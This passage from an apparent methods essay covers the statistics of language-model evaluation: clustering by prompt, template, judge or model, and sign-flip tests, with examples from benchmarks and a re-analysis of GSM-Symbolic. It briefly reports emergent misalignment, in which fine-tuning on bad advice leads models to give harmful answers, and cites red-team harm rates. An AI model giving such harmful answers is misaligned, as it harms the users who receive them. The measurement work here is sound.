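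Judd, Westfall and Kenny addressed the fallacy in 2012, before the work on power described earlier. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, cite their paper and apply the idea to language models. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times. They attributed 36% of the variance in originality to the prompts and another 12% to some models responding better than others to particular prompts. A random slope captures this second kind of variation.

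These percentages don't measure the effect of harmless rewording, because five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model to be a creative person. It is also unclear what population of prompts those ten represent.

### Weaknesses of mixed models

A mixed model has no fixed minimum number of versions, but with five versions it must estimate the variance of h_j from only five draws. The software may estimate a variance as exactly zero. Mandujano Reyes reports that a model for weakly clustered yes/no data estimated both of its random-effect variances as zero and became an ordinary regression without warning. In a message survey, a zero variance for the version slope would bring back the over-rejection that the model was meant to prevent. A zero estimate is unlikely when 50 respondents share a strong shift, because the versions then differ by far more than noise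 would produce, but it can happen in a small survey or with closely matched versions.

Długosz and colleagues fitted logistic mixed models to 20 language models' answers to mathematics questions, and some of the fits did not converge. They relied on a bootstrap that resampled groups of related questions. In several cases, its significance results differed from those of a single fit, sometimes even when the fit had produced no warning.

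The logit scale also changes the null hypothesis when preferences vary between shoppers. Suppose half the shoppers say "Yes" about 50% of the time and prefer sneakers by one logit, while the other half say "Yes" about 95% of the time and prefer boots by one logit. The average preference is zero in logits, but sneakers lead by almost 10 percentage points overall, because the first half favours sneakers by 24 points and the second half favours boots by only 5. A researcher who wants to test the difference in "Yes" rates should use the percentage calculation or convert the fitted model's results back to percentages.

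### Testing a single new wording

Acharyya and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to test whether the model answers one new query as it would answer some wording of an old one. Their null hypothesis is composite, meaning it allows many values. If equivalent wordings of the old query have "Yes" probabilities between a and b, the null hypothesis is that the new query's probability also lies in that range.

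The researcher samples m equivalent wordings, asks each one r times, and estimates its "Yes" rate. The test statistic is the distance from the new query's rate to the nearest of these rates, and the test rejects if this exceeds a threshold ε. The threshold must allow for gaps between the sampled rates. If the wordings' "Yes" probabilities are spread evenly between a and b, and the new query lies at one end of the range, the chance that no sampled wording is within ε of it is (1 − ε/(b − a))^m. To keep this chance at 5%, ε must be 45% of the range's width with five wordings and 14% with twenty, before allowing for randomness in the answers.

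Acharyya and colleagues asked their question about R.A. Fisher again in 72 wordings, varying Fisher's title and name, the verb, and the choice between "statistician" and "biostatistician". In one run, a pilot sample gave a range of 0.898 to 1, and the procedure selected 26 wordings with 192,307 replicates each and a threshold of 0.085. Their test largely stopped rejecting when only the dots in "R.A." changed. It rejected more often when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician" than when "geneticist" did. Generating all the answers took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost around $200.

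The number of replicates is large partly because the bound on the test's size is cautious. The bound includes the term 2m/√r, which alone is 12% for m = 26 wordings and r = 192,307 replicates, above the 10% level they chose. Their algorithm instead checks 2m/r, which is far smaller and does not match their theorem. The bound is loose, so the real size may well be below 10%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for this run. They acknowledge that the assumption of evenly spread probabilities is also doubtful, because their own estimates were not evenly spread.

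In the eight-version survey, the sneaker sentences had "Yes" rates between 46% and 59%. Six of the eight boots sentences had rates in that range, so with precise estimates this test would rarely reject for any of them. The sign-flip test still finds a difference between the averages, because a product can be less popular on average and have some sentences that do as well as some of its competitor's. Adding a more unusual wording of the old message can only widen the range and make a new query harder to distinguish. In contrast, adding versions helps the sign-flip test estimate the average.

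The composite-null test therefore suits a company that has chosen the exact text of a new advertisement and wants to know whether it performs differently from every reasonable rewording of the old one. A researcher who wants to compare sneakers with boots across all the ways a customer might ask for them has to use averages.

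## Where does the same problem arise in benchmarks and safety evaluations?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare language models. When researchers compare two models, the models correspond to the two messages and the tasks to the respondents. The analyst scores both models on every task and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. If many of the tasks come from one template, and some quirk of the template suits one model better, those tasks will tend to favour that model. A test that treats them as independent then over-rejects, just as the sign test does when simulated shoppers share a sentence.

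### Choosing what to flip

Every evaluation involves arbitrary choices that could have been different without changing what it measures, such as the template, the wording of the instructions or the judge (a language model that grades answers). The analyst should treat the largest group of answers that one such choice can shift together as the unit, and flip the sign of that whole group's difference. In the sneakers survey, this group was all the answers to one pair of prompt versions. Only shifts in the difference between the models matter. If a template makes tasks equally hard for both models, its effect cancels, as it does with matched prompt versions.

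Some choices, such as a system prompt used for all tasks, affect every answer. There is then only one group, and no rearrangement of the data can show how much the result depends on that prompt. The researcher has to repeat the evaluation with other system prompts or limit the conclusion to the one tested.

### Flipping families of tasks

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the sign-flip test in this way. The benchmark has 136 tasks in which a model must turn application code into a running system, grouped into 14 families of 3 to 18 tasks. One family consists of failing software builds to repair, and another of alerts that must go off during a fault and stay silent otherwise. Tasks in a family share much of their structure, so a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well.

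Each model attempts each task once and either solves it or fails. The difference on a task is +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both solve it or both fail. The analyst adds up the differences within each family and flips the signs of the 14 totals in every combination, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns.

Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 72. A gap of at least 30 tasks in either direction occurs in 24 of the 16,384 patterns, so p = 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini-3.6-Flash. A gap of at least three in either direction occurs in 9,728 patterns, so p = 0.59. The next table shows where Gemini-3.6-Flash gained and lost tasks relative to each of the other models.

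| Area | Families | Lead over Flash-Lite | Lead over Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging software in containers | 4 | +12 | −2 |
| Running and connecting services | 5 | +5 | +2 |
| Health monitoring | 4 | +11 | +1 |
| All of these combined | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 14 | +30 | +3 |

The lead over Flash-Lite appears in every area, so few sign patterns produce a gap as large. The lead over Sonnet 5 is small because gains in some areas nearly cancel losses in others, so most sign patterns produce a gap at least as large.

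Ding and colleagues also compared Sonnet 5 working alone with a junior engineer directing the same model. The engineer solved 23 of 25 tasks and the model alone solved 18. Their results differed on seven tasks, and the engineer won six of them, which gives p = 0.125 on a sign test. If the engineer had won all seven, the p-value would have been 0.016, but the conclusion would still have applied only to this engineer. All 25 comparisons depend on the choice of one person, so a permutation test about engineers in general could not flip their signs independently.

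All seven models in the benchmark also used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* re-analyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed a model's score relative to the other models, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's confidence intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once Messing included variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

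If harnesses mattered as much in FDE-Bench, the gap between two models would vary across harnesses with a standard deviation of about 5 points (3.5 × √2). Gemini-3.6-Flash would almost certainly keep its 22-point lead over Flash-Lite under a different harness, but it might lose its 2-point lead over Sonnet 5. Running thousands more tasks under the same harness wouldn't show whether it would.

### Many answers to a few prompts

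Safety researchers often sample many answers to each prompt, because a model may give a harmful answer only occasionally. Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice about one subject makes it give harmful answers about others. In one experiment, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned. But the answers came from only 83 prompts, and 1,200 of the answers came from just eight prompts.

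If the 2,100 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 25.8% to 29.6%. Nadaf, who uses the prompt as the unit of inference, reports an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, which is about 3.5 times as wide. This corresponds to a design effect of 12 and an effective sample size of about 175. Some of the extra width may come from differences between the experiment's three training runs.

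Paraphrases of a prompt belong in the same unit as the original, since they share its subject and often its structure. Kaur makes this point about red-team benchmarks, which try to provoke harmful answers with prompts built from a limited number of templates and paraphrase families. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If they come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is 153 and the limit rises to 1.9%.

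Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this calculation gives only a rough approximation. The beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, is more accurate. Under this model, a family of 25 is as likely to produce no harmful answer as about 12 independent prompts. The 520 prompts are therefore equivalent to about 257 independent ones, and the limit is 1.2%, twice what it would be if all 520 were independent.

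Confusing the units can also make a published rate hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single answers, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 sampled answers were harmful. Dividing 4 by 1,640 wouldn't give the rate per answer, because 4 is the number of prompts. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled answers were affected.

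The same problem is more extreme in human red-teaming. An expert may send a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, so the opening can influence everything that follows. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or random seed.

### When the unit is debatable

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved when the analysis treated the questions as independent, and six were unresolved when it clustered them by subject.

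The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 percentage points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this gap. The correlation between questions in the same subject was only 0.036, but each subject has about 859 questions, so the design effect is 31.5. This raises the number of questions needed to 13,621.

As in the survey, whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. Questions are the right unit for a claim about these 14 subjects, and subjects are the right unit for a claim about which model knows more in general. Kotawala also clustered the questions by four difficulty levels, which left all nine gaps unresolved. The rule gives no reason to do this, because the difficulty levels sort the questions afterwards and are not a sample of anything.

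The unit can be much larger than a prompt. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each, and recorded the refusals. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Clustering the answers by prompt gives a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3, while clustering by model gives 5.7 to 77.6. The wider interval is the relevant one because the comparison is between companies' models, and all of a model's answers share its training and filters. Anthropic's models clearly refused more, but the study included only four of them, so the size of the difference is much less certain.

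*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares how alike models' answers are with how alike people's are. Its sign-flip tests use one difference per prompt, but it also reports an interval computed by resampling whole languages. The average gap was 0.200, with an interval of 0.186 to 0.214 over prompts and 0.169 to 0.228 over languages. The wider interval is still far from zero, so the choice of unit made little practical difference.

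### How large the shared shift is

Judges can contribute more error than wording does. Messing measured the sources of variance in AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judges decide whether answers are safe. The choice of judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5%.

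That last figure covers only the effect that wording has on all the judges alike. Another 12.4% came from wordings affecting judges differently. These shares describe a design with three judges and five wordings, which averages out much of the variation. With one judge and one wording, Messing's formula puts the interaction between them at over 40% of the variance, more than any other source, so a lab with a single judge can't ignore wording. Each wording shifts that judge's verdicts on all the answers, much as a sentence about sneakers shifts the responses of all the shoppers played by one model.

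Messing's variance shares are for a model's average score, not the difference between two models' scores. A judge's general strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but a preference for one model's style does not. Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out this interaction between judge and model.

Wording mattered even less on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key and no judge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the three terms involving wording contributed 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The estimate depends heavily on which wordings the researcher accepts as equivalent. Excluding this one was reasonable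 because it changed the required format, but a researcher could easily miss a less obvious fault.

Leaving out all these sources made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, so correct confidence intervals would be two to three times as wide. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, Messing replaced the voters with one judge and one wording. A nominal 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that judge's preferences under that wording.

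*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes far more variance to prompt changes than Messing does. Its estimate is roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models tested and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For MMLU, the estimate is over half, compared with Messing's 2.7%.

Most of this disagreement arises because the two studies measure different things. Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, calculate the variance of each question's score across altered prompts, average it over the questions, and divide by the total variance. Suppose a model always gets 120 of 200 questions right and 40 wrong, and the wording determines whether it gets each of the other 40 right or wrong, independently and with equal probability. The variance within questions is 40/200 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so prompts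 account for 24%. Yet the average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, because independent changes on the 40 questions mostly cancel out.

Such flips resemble individual shifts in the survey, and a test that treats questions as independent handles them correctly. The Brittlebench share therefore doesn't measure how much wording moves all the answers together. It also includes randomness between runs, since the study ran each prompt only once, so Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of the alterations.

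The alterations were also harsher than a change of wording, since they included typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks as well as paraphrases. For each type, Romanou and colleagues report the largest fall in accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. Typos and similar changes to words lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrases lowered it by about a point or less for seven of the eight models, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. These average falls are better evidence about shared shifts than the variance shares are, and they suggest that paraphrases usually cause small shifts.

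A small shift can still matter if the effect under study is also small. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether the model's answer changes. Fourteen effects were significant when compared with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, but twelve of them were no longer significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. However, the two comparisons used different statistics, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the difference in results came from the new baseline.

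### Re-analysing GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues created the GSM-Symbolic benchmark to test whether models reason about school mathematics or rely on questions they saw in training. They turned each of 100 published questions into a template and generated 50 variants of it with new names and numbers. Performance fell consistently across 25 models, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

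A drop across 25 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all answered the same questions. If the models were independent and each equally likely to improve or decline, the chance of all of them moving in the same direction would be about 1 in 17 million. But they are no more independent than shoppers who read the same sentence, and any accidental difference in difficulty between the originals and the variants would affect all of them. Długosz and colleagues found such a difference, because the numbers in the variants tend to be larger.

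They retested 20 of the models, treating the templates as a random sample. Their bootstrap resamples whole templates, so it allows for variants being harder than the original in some templates and easier in others. Only 8 models showed a significant effect at the 5% level, before any correction for running 20 tests.

The other 12 models may still have done worse on the variants. Each template has 50 variants but only one original, so the 100 originals limit the precision of the estimated drop. If a model solves 80% of the questions and half of the variance lies within templates, the standard error of the drop is about 2.9 percentage points. A drop smaller than about 5.6 points would then not be significant, and generating more variants would barely reduce the standard error.

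Four of the eight models with a significant effect lost it when Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers. For five of the eight, the effect was not significant in any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The original format was also an arbitrary choice shared by every answer, and analyzing only those answers couldn't have revealed how much depended on it. For two of these five models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The original conclusion may therefore be right about some models, but the evidence doesn't support it for language models in general. The re-analysis covers only open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it can't show how today's leading models would perform.
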